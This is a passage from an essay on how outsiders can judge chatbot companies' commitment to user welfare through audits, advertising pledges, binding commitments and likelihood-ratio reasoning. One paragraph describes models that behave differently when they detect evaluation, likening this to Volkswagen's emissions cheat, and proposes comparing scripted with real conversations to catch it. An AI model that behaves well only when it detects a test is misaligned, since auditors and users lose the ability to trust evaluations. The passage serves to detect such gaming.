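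OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Its published protocols have sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because assessors and laboratories often recruit from each other.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that by 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The complaint suggests that Apollo's access was too narrow, but it is also fairly good evidence that Apollo was free to speak, since Apollo made it less than three weeks into a four-month project.

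Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by an organisation that has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company have the final say on so much of it. That standard is fair for an audit meant to settle a dispute, but it may be too strict for a first attempt, because nobody has yet shown how to give outsiders unrestricted access to a laboratory that also has to guard against spies.

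The agreements are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. By November, the company had admitted a serious security failure and signed a White House accord that includes independent assessments, and California had just sued it. Under that pressure, even a company indifferent to safety might have signed similar agreements to gain trust. OpenAI would have given stronger evidence by extending them to something nobody was demanding. For example, it could let six outsiders spend four months examining its holdout tests and its records of how user feedback shapes training.

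### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires audits only of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes these companies pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor the necessary access to data and premises. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and a company may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

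This prevents some obvious conflicts of interest. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Gujarat's three-year limit was also much stricter than a ten-year one.

Article 40 lets outside researchers request unpublished data from a designated company once a national regulator has vetted them. They must be studying systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, or ways to reduce those risks. A company can ask the regulator to change the request if providing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security weakness, but it has to propose another way of providing the data. This access may be more useful than the yearly audit for studying long-term dependence, because the researchers choose the question.

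Neither article applies to a chatbot, however popular, until the Commission designates the service. The Act was written for platforms that spread users' posts and for web search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission was then assessing whether to designate it. If a designation covered only search, an auditor might never examine the conversations of people who confide in ChatGPT. Anyone judging an audit should therefore check whether the service is on the Commission's public list and what its entry covers.

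The Commission can more easily apply the Act to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026, it opened an investigation under the Act into how the social network X had deployed Grok, its built-in chatbot.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but as passed it doesn't require an audit. The assessments it covers concern catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that slowly made a million people lonelier would fall outside that definition. A company could therefore truthfully say that it follows California's rules on outside assessment even if nobody had examined how its chatbot affects users.

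### Questions to ask about an audit

The table applies a short checklist to the reformed system in Gujarat, Transluce's pilot and the European audits.

| Question | Gujarat after the reform | Transluce at OpenAI | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The two sides agreed, and OpenAI approves the staff | The company |
| Who paid? | A central fund | Nobody pays a fee, but OpenAI covers costs | The company |
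| Who set the questions? | The regulator | The two sides, by negotiation | The law |
| What can the company refuse? | It can't dismiss the auditor | Any request for more access, but Transluce reports refusals | Very little, if the auditor needs it |
| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models | The company, which may remove confidential material |
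| What happens after a failure? | The regulator can fine or close the plant | The board's committee gets the full report | The company must respond, and the Commission can fine it for breaking the law |

A weak answer to one question can matter more than good answers to the others. For example, Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment, and OpenAI will control the access, so Transluce has some reason to avoid a quarrel. Its commitment to publish refusals discourages leniency, because a lenient report with a long list of refusals would look odd.

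People reading an audit often forget to ask who chose what it tests. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A company may know better than anyone where its models are likely to fail. But if it also chooses which failures count, the audit can be rigorous without testing what users want to know.

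The consequences of failing an audit deserve at least as much attention. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because accurate readings could bring fines or closure. If a chatbot company can fail an audit and change nothing, the auditor has still given the public useful information, but the company gave up less by agreeing to the audit than it seemed to.

### Certificates and what they could add

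Few parents will work through a checklist like this, which is one reason for proposals to certify chatbots. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that buyers can't tell careful AI companies from those that only sound careful, so they discount every company's claims. A company that spends heavily on safety then can't charge more for it. Even among 56 venture-capital practitioners in a survey cited in the paper, only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good, though 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible practices were more likely to do well financially.

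Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certificates based on outcomes, meaning what happens to people who use a product, rather than on outputs such as test scores. Outcomes are the right thing to certify for chatbots, because a model could give the approved answer to every test question about loneliness while its heaviest users saw less and less of their friends.

Outcomes are also much harder to measure. A certifier would need months of data and a comparison group, and the company might have replaced the model by the time it finished. The certifier could instead certify the company's process for tracking users, and withdraw the certificate if the company stopped tracking them. That would be quicker but would bring back some of the weakness the proposal is meant to fix.

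A certificate also turns a range of results into a pass or a fail. In Gujarat, false readings clustered just under the legal limit. If a certifier allowed 1% of users to show signs of dependence, companies might work hard to get from 1.1% to 0.9% and then stop. Publishing the figure alongside the certificate would give them a reason to keep improving.

### How to pass an audit without deserving to

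The easiest way to pass an audit is to agree on a narrow scope. A company that is confident about its crisis hotlines but worried about its chatbot's flattery can invite an audit of only the hotlines. Even if the auditor is completely honest, the result is no evidence about dependence if a product that made its users dependent could have passed just as easily.

A company that knows when assessors will arrive and leave can also postpone a risky experiment until they have gone, or make break reminders more frequent while they are there. The remedy in Gujarat was unannounced visits. A chatbot auditor can do better by choosing random dates from the past year and asking for the logs, because the company can't change how it behaved on those days. This works only if the company was required to keep its logs before it knew the dates.

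A shortage of time can have a similar effect without any bad faith. Mother Jones reports that the outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A company can therefore share many documents without any person reading most of them.

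A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable systems increasingly do this, and Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed how awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when software recognised a laboratory test. A chatbot could behave similarly without its company intending it. If training rewards a model for good behaviour in conversations that look like tests, the model may learn to recognise tests.

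To check for this, an auditor can compare scripted conversations with real ones on the same subject. Suppose the chatbot suggests contacting a friend in 80% of scripted conversations about loneliness but only 15% of real ones. Some of that gap may exist because scripts are blunter than people, so the auditor should also replay real conversations, with the users' consent, and see whether the replies change. If a gap remains, the auditor has good reason to trust the logs over the tests.

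### When a company has good reasons to refuse

Companies usually cite privacy, security or trade secrets when they withhold data, and they can be sincere about any of these. A useful test is whether the company offers another way to answer the auditor's question, as Article 40 requires of designated services.

To protect privacy, the auditor can write a program that the company runs on its own computers under supervision, releasing only totals. The company can also add a little random noise to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in it. Under a common method called differential privacy, a strict setting changes a count by about 10 people on average. That makes no difference to a count of 100,000 users in the heaviest-use group, but it would ruin a count of 12 people in one village, which is the kind of count an auditor shouldn't have. Each extra answer reveals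 a little more, so the two sides have to agree to limit the number of questions or accept more noise. For most welfare questions, an auditor needs no names and few complete conversations, and can get those few from people who volunteer them.

Security is a strong reason to keep a model's files in-house, but having auditors work on site on the company's own machines, as in the Transluce pilot, addresses most of that concern. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold a chart of how long teenagers stay up talking to a chatbot. Companies also ask for time to fix problems before an auditor publishes, which makes sense for a flaw that a hacker could exploit. Nobody can exploit the finding that a product makes people lonelier, and users would benefit from hearing it early. A fixed delay, such as 30 days, would let the company check the facts without letting it hold up the report until interest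 had faded.

Companies mention legal risk less often, but it can discourage them from agreeing to audits, just as it discourages them from publishing figures. If a law barred plaintiffs from using the findings of voluntary audits, more companies might agree to them. But families who had suffered real harm could lose their best evidence, and a careless company could commission an audit just for the legal protection. Requiring every large company to undergo the same audit would remove much of the disadvantage of being candid without depriving those families of evidence.

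Of the reasons a company might give for withholding material, trade secrecy is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the company can't prove that a document is sensitive without showing it. The instructions for training a model may be worth billions to a rival. A statement that the company rewarded the model for daily return visits could be very embarrassing, but it is probably worth very little to rivals, who can guess it. When an auditor and a company disagree about such a statement, a referee both accept could read the full document and decide within a week. Under Transluce's terms, the last appeal goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an outside referee would be a clear improvement.

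## Commitments a company cannot easily withdraw

An auditor can establish how a company has behaved, but users also need to know whether that behavior will continue. A company can give up income, gain trust as a result, and start taking that income again once people stop paying attention.

Suppose, in the same arbitrary units as before, that going without advertising costs a committed company 6 a year and an engagement-first company 15. Schools respond to a promise to stay ad-free by signing three-year contracts worth 20 in total to either company. If the companies must keep the promise for all three years, the committed company gives up 18 and ends up 2 ahead, while the engagement-first company gives up 45 and loses 25. But if they can bring in ads after a year and keep the contracts, the engagement-first company gives up only 15 and ends up 5 ahead. Both companies would then make the promise,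 so it wouldn't help schools tell them apart.

### Williamson's hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson examined a similar problem between firms in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to build a plant that only one customer can use, because the customer could cancel its orders once the plant is finished. Williamson proposed that the customer give a hostage, something of value that it forfeits if it breaks its word. The term comes from rulers who handed over relatives to guarantee a treaty.

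In the example of the schools, each company could deposit a sum that it loses if it introduces ads within three years. Any deposit above 5 exceeds what the engagement-first company would gain by making the promise and dropping it after a year, so it won't make the promise. Once an engagement-first company has made the promise, however, it saves 30 by dropping it after the first year, so only a deposit above 30 gives it a reason to continue. A small deposit can therefore reveal what a company intends, but users need a large one if the company's managers or intentions might later change.

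Williamson also saw that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to seize it. If the schools could keep a forfeited deposit, they would have a reason to allege false breaches. A hostage works better when it is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. The company could agree, for instance, that a forfeited deposit goes to a charity neither side controls, and that an outside referee decides whether the company broke its word.

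### Two promises about advertising

Early in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about advertising. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised that Claude would remain free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that even clearly separate ads would give it a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. But Anthropic left itself room to change the policy, saying that if it needed to revisit the approach, it would be "transparent about our reasons for doing so".

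OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans in the United States on 9 February. It had published its principles in January and restated them at the launch in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Some of its limits had no end date, while others applied only to the test.

| Promise | How long it was to last | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no ads in Claude | No end date, but open to review | Claude still has no ads |
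| OpenAI: a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan | "Always" | Plus, Pro and Enterprise have no ads |
| OpenAI: answers independent of ads | "Always" | OpenAI repeated the promise in October |
| OpenAI: no ads near topics such as health, mental health or politics | "During our test" | OpenAI accepts some health and finance ads |

The last row doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it could accept advertisers that sell health products without placing their ads beside conversations about illness. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the advertising rules had changed four times since March.

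A company can also keep a promise as worded while changing the product it covers. On 30 October, OpenAI switched on a feature that rewrites an ad's text to fit the conversation without the advertiser approving each version, though advertisers can opt out, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. OpenAI can still truthfully say that ads are separate from answers, but an ad written for one person's conversation may feel much more like advice than a banner does.

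By then the test had become a large business, with ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI had tied limits to "our test", so whether they still applied depended on what it chose to call a test.

### Is an ad-free pledge cheap for Anthropic?

Anthropic gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because fewer people use Claude. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT. OpenAI's ads were bringing in about $2 billion a year in November. At the same ad revenue per user, Anthropic would make roughly $360 million a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*, or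 $68 billion at an annual rate. Refusing ads would then cost Anthropic about 0.5% of its revenue, while ads supply about 4% of OpenAI's.

This estimate is rough because it applies American audience figures to worldwide income. It may also be too high, since subscribers probably wouldn't see ads on Claude either.

The pledge may even make Anthropic money. The company earned $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage-based fees, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. Much of that came from businesses, which have good reason to prefer an AI model for their staff that advertisers can't influence. A company that prioritized engagement but had the same customers would probably have made the same pledge, so the pledge is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

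Going without ads removes one reason to encourage heavy use, but usage fees create another, because a customer who relies on Claude for more work pays more.

OpenAI's firmest promise is that it will "always" offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads. This costs it little, since people pay for the ad-free plans. It has also promised to keep ads away from conversations about health and mental health, but only "during our test." That promise probably costs it more, because people bring ChatGPT many such questions and advertisers would pay to reach them.

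Anthropic's pledge not to run ads will become better evidence if keeping it becomes expensive and the company still does. Digiday reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with some commitments running to 2045. The company told investors in its prospectus that free users might never start paying. If growth from business customers slows, Anthropic will have much more reason to sell advertisers access to those users.

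### What would stop a reversal

Anthropic put its reputation at stake by advertising the pledge around the Super Bowl. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives the campaign's slogan as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." If ads do come to Claude, anyone, including Anthropic's rivals, will be able to replay those commercials. Breaking the pledge would therefore hurt the company's reputation, although nobody can say in advance how much.

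Other companies have survived similar embarrassment. Digiday points out that Netflix resisted advertising for years, then launched a plan with ads in 2022 after losing subscribers. Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and ChatGPT had them less than two years later. Neither company had promised to pay anyone if it introduced ads.

If Anthropic introduced ads, its business customers could punish it faster than the public could, since many can cut their usage or leave at short notice. But if the ads appeared only in the free version, those customers would never see them and might not care.

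The pledge could also weaken gradually without a formal reversal. Shirley Marschall, an advertising-technology expert, told Digiday that Anthropic still plans to help users find and buy products, and that retailers will want to pay for a place in Claude's recommendations. Taking money for a recommendation would break the promise that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, but it is less clear whether taking a commission on a purchase the user asked for would. Anthropic could settle the question now by stating which payments it will refuse.

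### From "sexbot avatar" to adult mode

In August 2025, the journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. Such a feature would probably have increased use, so he was claiming credit for a sacrifice. But few large companies would have wanted the scandal, whatever their motives, so the restraint was weak evidence even at the time.

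Two months later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*, he said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films. This doesn't strictly contradict the August remark, since written erotica is not an avatar and a company can respect adults' choices while caring about their welfare. But OpenAI forfeited nothing by moving towards the kind of product it had taken credit for avoiding, and anyone who had trusted it more because of that remark had no protection.

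Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI aimed to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. The company's well-being council objected in January, as did some employees and investors, and in March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. Thubron reports that OpenAI was also dropping what it called "side quests" to concentrate on business products, and had closed its video app, Sora, less than a week earlier. Investors had also seen sexualised images made with Grok cause trouble for Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI therefore had several commercial reasons to stop, and a company in its position that put engagement first might well have stopped too.

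In September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and the plan to allow it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI can withdraw an indefinite pause as easily as the original restraint. It could turn its wish for long-term research into a commitment by naming the study, promising to publish it before any launch and letting its council decide whether the results are good enough.

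### Devices that bind

The simplest way to bind a company is to write the promise into its contracts. A school district buying 10,000 accounts can demand the right to leave with a refund if the company adds ads or removes a protection. Individual users have less power, because they accept standard terms that the company can usually amend. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered refunds in its statement on advertising. If OpenAI agreed to pay each of its 100 million subscribers $20 for breaking a particular promise, it would put $2 billion at risk, as much as its ads were earning in a year. Refunds don't help people who use a chatbot for free, so a company would have to offer something else, such as a payment to charity.

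A public promise can bind a company even without a contract, because consumer-protection law forbids deceiving customers. Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. A court can decide whether Claude contains ads, but it would struggle to decide whether OpenAI puts "user trust and user experience over revenue". Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some promises specific enough to test, and US states have shown with TikTok that they will compare a company's public statements with its records. But it is much easier to punish a company for breaking a promise secretly than for withdrawing it openly. If Anthropic announced ads for next spring and explained why, users might have little to sue over.

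Shareholders bear the cost of fines and refunds, while executives who weaken a protection may get a bonus for the extra revenue. A board could change that by tying part of their pay to a welfare measure, such as the share of heavy users who say they want to cut down but can't. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. It isn't clear that any chatbot company has done the same for users' welfare. Executives could try to improve the measure without helping users, so an outsider should calculate it, and the board should have to publish any change to the formula.

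Anthropic and OpenAI have both bound themselves through their charters as public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose is too broad to rule out ads. OpenAI justifies its ads as a way to give more people access to AI. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the directors' duty, so users can't enforce it.

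Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust chooses three of the seven directors alone, but it can appoint or remove a fourth only with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust could still make it harder for outside investors to force ads on the company, but it would do less to stop founders who wanted ads.

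A narrower clause would bind the company more tightly. Anthropic could write into its charter that Claude will carry no ads unless the trust approves them in a published vote. The company would give up little by adding this clause if it expected to keep its pledge.

A chatbot company could also accept liability in advance. For example, it might agree to pay for a teenager's treatment, without a court fight over fault, if a promised alert never arrived. OpenAI accepted a different kind of liability in November 2023, when it promised to defend its business customers against copyright claims and pay the costs. It could price that risk and win customers by taking it on. Harm to a user's mental health is much harder to price because a chatbot is rarely the only cause, so even a committed company might accept liability only for a specific failure that its own records could confirm. Settling a lawsuit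 after the harm, as Character.AI has done, is not the same commitment because the company put nothing at risk beforehand.

### Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement is more binding than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has promised about advertising, but Meta accepted it during a trial. Four of the states suing it had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties, according to Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, plus another $5.3 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions.

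Under the proposed terms, Meta would limit teenagers in the participating states to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting direct messages, and only a parent could extend the time. Meta would also block most of both apps by default between midnight and 6 a.m., and interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use. These limits would be far stricter than TikTok's 60-minute limit, which teenagers could pass by entering a code. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance for five years, according to The Western Journal's *Zuckerberg's Meta Agrees to Pay $18 Billion*.

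The settlement may help teenagers a great deal, but it is very weak evidence of whether Meta cares about them, because almost any company facing penalties on that scale would have signed. The full $18 billion spread over ten years is $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, who refused to join, called the payments "peanuts", according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The deal still needed a court's approval when Meta announced it, and it left personalised recommendations and targeted advertising largely unchanged.

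Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. That request and Character.AI's support for a national ban on AI companions for minors are both weak evidence of motive, because a company that puts engagement first would also want its rivals restricted.

Meta would provide better evidence by giving the same limits to teenagers in Florida and New Mexico, which are not part of the settlement. Keeping the limits everywhere after its obligations end would be even more convincing.

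### The case for room to change

A company that cares about its users may have a good reason not to bind itself permanently. Anthropic wrote in its advertising pledge that it still has much to learn about how AI models affect people, and some early findings have been surprising. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, people using an expressive voice were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. A company that had permanently banned expressive voices as too seductive might have removed a better option than text.

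Even an ad-free pledge could turn out badly. If the price of computing rose and Anthropic had to choose between showing a few clearly labelled ads and closing its free version, people who couldn't afford a subscription might prefer the ads.

A severe penalty can also deter the companies that users would most want to make the promise. In the example of the schools, the committed company gained 2 by staying ad-free for three years. Suppose it deposits 35 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will discover after one year that the rule harms users. Breaking the promise would then cost it the deposit but save it 12 over the remaining two years, a net loss of 23. A 10% chance of that loss is an expected loss of 2.3, which is more than the gain of 2, so the company would refuse to sign.

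The company could sign if an outside panel was allowed to release it without penalty when there was evidence that the rule was hurting users. An engagement-first company would gain little from this exit, because the panel wouldn't accept lower revenue as a reason. The panel's independence matters as much as the size of the deposit, so the company shouldn't be able to replace the panel's members during the three years.

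How long a rule should last depends on how settled the evidence is. Nobody knows the best interval between break reminders, so a company might promise only to run a holdout test every year and publish the result. It can safely commit for much longer to not using conversations about suicide to choose ads, because new research is very unlikely to show that users need such ads.

Users also need protection for what they have already said. If Anthropic dropped its pledge to keep Claude free of ads, it would still hold years of conversations with people who had confided in Claude on that understanding. It could promise now to give six months' notice of any change and never to use those earlier conversations for advertising. Anthropic could then still change its business, but it couldn't profit from what the pledge had encouraged people to say.

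## Weighing several signals from one company

By the time a parent or regulator looks closely at a chatbot company, it has usually done a dozen things that bear on users' welfare. Simply counting them would favour whichever company issues the most press releases. A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. List everything relevant that the company has done, including what counts against it.
2. Date each item against lawsuits, new laws and scandals.
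3. Group the items that share a cause.
4. Estimate a low, middle and high likelihood ratio for each group.
5. Write down which new evidence would change the verdict.

### Combining two signals

Marlow, an invented chatbot company, has stopped its chatbot from hinting that it has more to say when users try to leave. 60% of committed companies and 20% of engagement-first companies would do this, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Marlow also publishes figures on its heaviest users. 50% of committed companies and 25% of engagement-first companies would do that, which gives a ratio of 2.

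Suppose a judge starts with a 30% chance that Marlow is committed. Out of 1,000 such companies, 180 committed and 140 engagement-first ones remove the hints, so the first signal raises the chance to 56%, as in the earlier example with the same rates. If the two decisions are independent within each kind of company, 90 of the 180 and 35 of the 140 also publish the figures. So 90 of the 125 companies that do both are committed, or 72%. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 3 and then by 2 gives the same answer.

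If the second signal were not the figures but an award that a children's charity gives to every company that removes the hints, all 180 committed companies and all 140 engagement-first ones would receive it. The chance would therefore stay at 56%, the same as after the first signal. The award looks impressive because it also has a ratio of 3 when taken alone, but a judge who multiplied by 3 twice would wrongly reach 79%.

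Most pairs of signals fall between these extremes, so the judge needs to estimate how common the second signal is among companies that have already sent the first. If 65% of the committed companies that removed the hints also published figures, and 50% of the engagement-first companies that removed them did, the chance that the company is committed would rise from 56% to about 63%.

These percentages are guesses, and a sceptic could reasonably make less generous ones. With independent ratios of 1.5 and 1.2 instead of 3 and 2, the same two actions would raise the chance from 30% to only 44%. Two judges using these different ratios would disagree about whether Marlow was probably committed, even though they agreed on everything the company had done.

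### Protections that follow a lawsuit

A lawsuit can lead a company to add several protections at once. Suppose a company adds three, each with a ratio of 3 in ordinary times. Treating them as independent gives a 92% chance that the company is committed. But if a family had just sued, perhaps 90% of committed companies and 80% of engagement-first ones would have added each protection, so each ratio would be only 1.125 and the three together would give 38%. If the company's lawyers had recommended all three as a package, the judge should count them as one signal, which gives 33%.

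Meta's measures for its AI products show why timing matters. In October 2025, a month after the FTC ordered Meta to answer questions about companion chatbots, the company previewed controls that would let parents block AI characters. In January 2026, it announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to the characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone whose account listed a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta's software flagged as a likely teenager. Meta said that parents had asked for more insight and control, but a trial in New Mexico over the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms was days away, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update*.

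Withdrawing a product gives up more use than adding controls, so the pause would have been good evidence of care if no trial had been near. But it came just before a trial, when a company that put engagement first would also have had a strong reason to pause the product.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, reported that by July Meta was adding alerts to its general chatbot, Meta AI, to tell parents when a child discusses suicide or self-harm. On the same day, Priyadarshini (2026), in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, reported new protections for teenagers at OpenAI. The timing suggests that the two rivals were responding to the same pressure or to each other, though it may be a coincidence.

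The pressure on Meta grew on 6 August, when a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta settled with the states three weeks later, and a federal judge signed the settlement the day it was announced (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). Meta (2026) presented the agreement as building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) presents it as the end of a lawsuit over features that drive compulsive use.

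That day, Colorado's attorney general said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). In October, Meta gave parents supervision tools in the Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics a child has asked about but can't read the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). They can also restrict use, and the tools are available worldwide (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*). Showing topics seems a sensible compromise between a parent's worry and a teenager's privacy. But anyone judging Meta's signals should group these tools with the July alerts, because Meta had good legal reasons for both.

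### What dates can show about Google

Google's record is harder to judge. Android Authority's *Love Gemini?* (January 2026) reported finding a break reminder in a test version of the Google app, with a message that Gemini is an AI and not human. Users couldn't get the reminder yet, and the code didn't show whether it would be on by default.

In March, the family of a 36-year-old Florida man sued Google, alleging that Gemini had drawn him into violent missions and pushed him towards suicide. Google replied that the chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. bzh.life's *Google додасть у Gemini інструменти підтримки психічного здоров’я*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the changes Google announced in April in the context of such lawsuits. The break reminder can't have been a response to this suit, because Google was already working on it in January.

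The April changes included a one-touch link to crisis helplines that stays visible for the rest of a conversation. Kumari's *Google updates Gemini with mental health support features and safety tools* reports that Google also promised helplines $30 million over three years. Both measures may do a lot of good, but Google has little reason to expect either to reduce use of Gemini, so a company that puts engagement first could have offered them too.

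Google's rules for younger users are better evidence, though they are a less prominent part of the announcement. They bar Gemini from presenting itself as a human or a companion. Globalist's *Google punta sul benessere digitale* (2026) adds that Gemini is supposed to avoid language that simulates intimacy, to prevent emotional dependence. A chatbot that follows such rules probably gives some teenagers less reason to come back. Google announced the rules more than six months before New York's governor signed a law with similar restrictions, although other states' laws and the March lawsuit were already putting pressure on the company. Someone would still have to test whether Gemini follows the rules after an hour of conversation.

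In November, Google appeared to be building two more protections. *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits* (Oberoi, 2026) described the first on 2 November, and *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) described the second on 6 November. The same day, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported a lawsuit over a girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and methods of suicide.

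Unless the family's lawyers had warned Google well in advance, that suit probably didn't prompt either feature, because writing the code takes time. But Meta had announced similar alerts in July, and several state laws were due to take effect in January, so Google may still have been responding to outside pressure. Until Google releases the features, anyone judging the company should give them almost no weight, because it can still drop them without breaking a promise.

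### Marlow's full record

Marlow's record includes more than the two signals considered so far. In January it promised to publish figures on its heaviest users every July. In March it removed the hints for both adults and teenagers, though no law or lawsuit required it to. A family sued Marlow in May. In June the company announced parental alerts, break reminders for teenagers and an expert council. It published the promised figures in July and won the charity's award in August. In September it began sending daily notifications to people who had stopped using the chatbot.

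Marlow's website lists everything except the lawsuit and the notifications. Anyone judging the company has to include both, although only the notifications are Marlow's own choice. The lawsuit is an unproven claim, and it matters here mainly because it explains June's announcements. An engagement-first company is more likely to send such notifications than a welfare-first one, so their likelihood ratio is below 1.

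| Signal or group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hints | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Promising and publishing heavy-use figures | 1.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Alerts, reminders and council after the lawsuit | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Award for removing the hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Daily notifications to absent users | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| All ratios multiplied | 0.9 | 4.62 | 11.7 |
| Chance that Marlow is committed, starting from 30% | 28% | 66% | 83% |

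The middle estimates favour Marlow, but the low ones leave the judge slightly more doubtful than at the start. If the judge's errors are unrelated, the low values are unlikely to all be right. But the errors may well be related, because someone who distrusts companies will tend to choose low ratios throughout. The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the middle ratios, a judge who started at 10% would reach 34%, and one who started at 50% would reach 82%.

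The judge can now ask which fact would change the verdict most. Suppose a former employee reveals that Marlow removed the hints because its tests showed the hints made subscribers cancel. An engagement-first company would have done the same, so the ratio for this signal would fall from 3 to about 1, and the middle estimate from 66% to 40%. A journalist who can interview Marlow only once should therefore ask about such tests before the expert council.

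Writing this down early also makes bad news harder to explain away. A judge who has already decided that a reversal on the hints would count heavily against Marlow can't easily dismiss one later as a routine product change.

### Why a single score misleads

Many readers will want a company's whole record reduced to one score. Investors have tried this with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, tested how much the choice of rating affects who appears to be greenwashing. They took 200 large European companies in four high-emission sectors and calculated for each one, using data for 2023:

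gap = disclosure score − emissions performance

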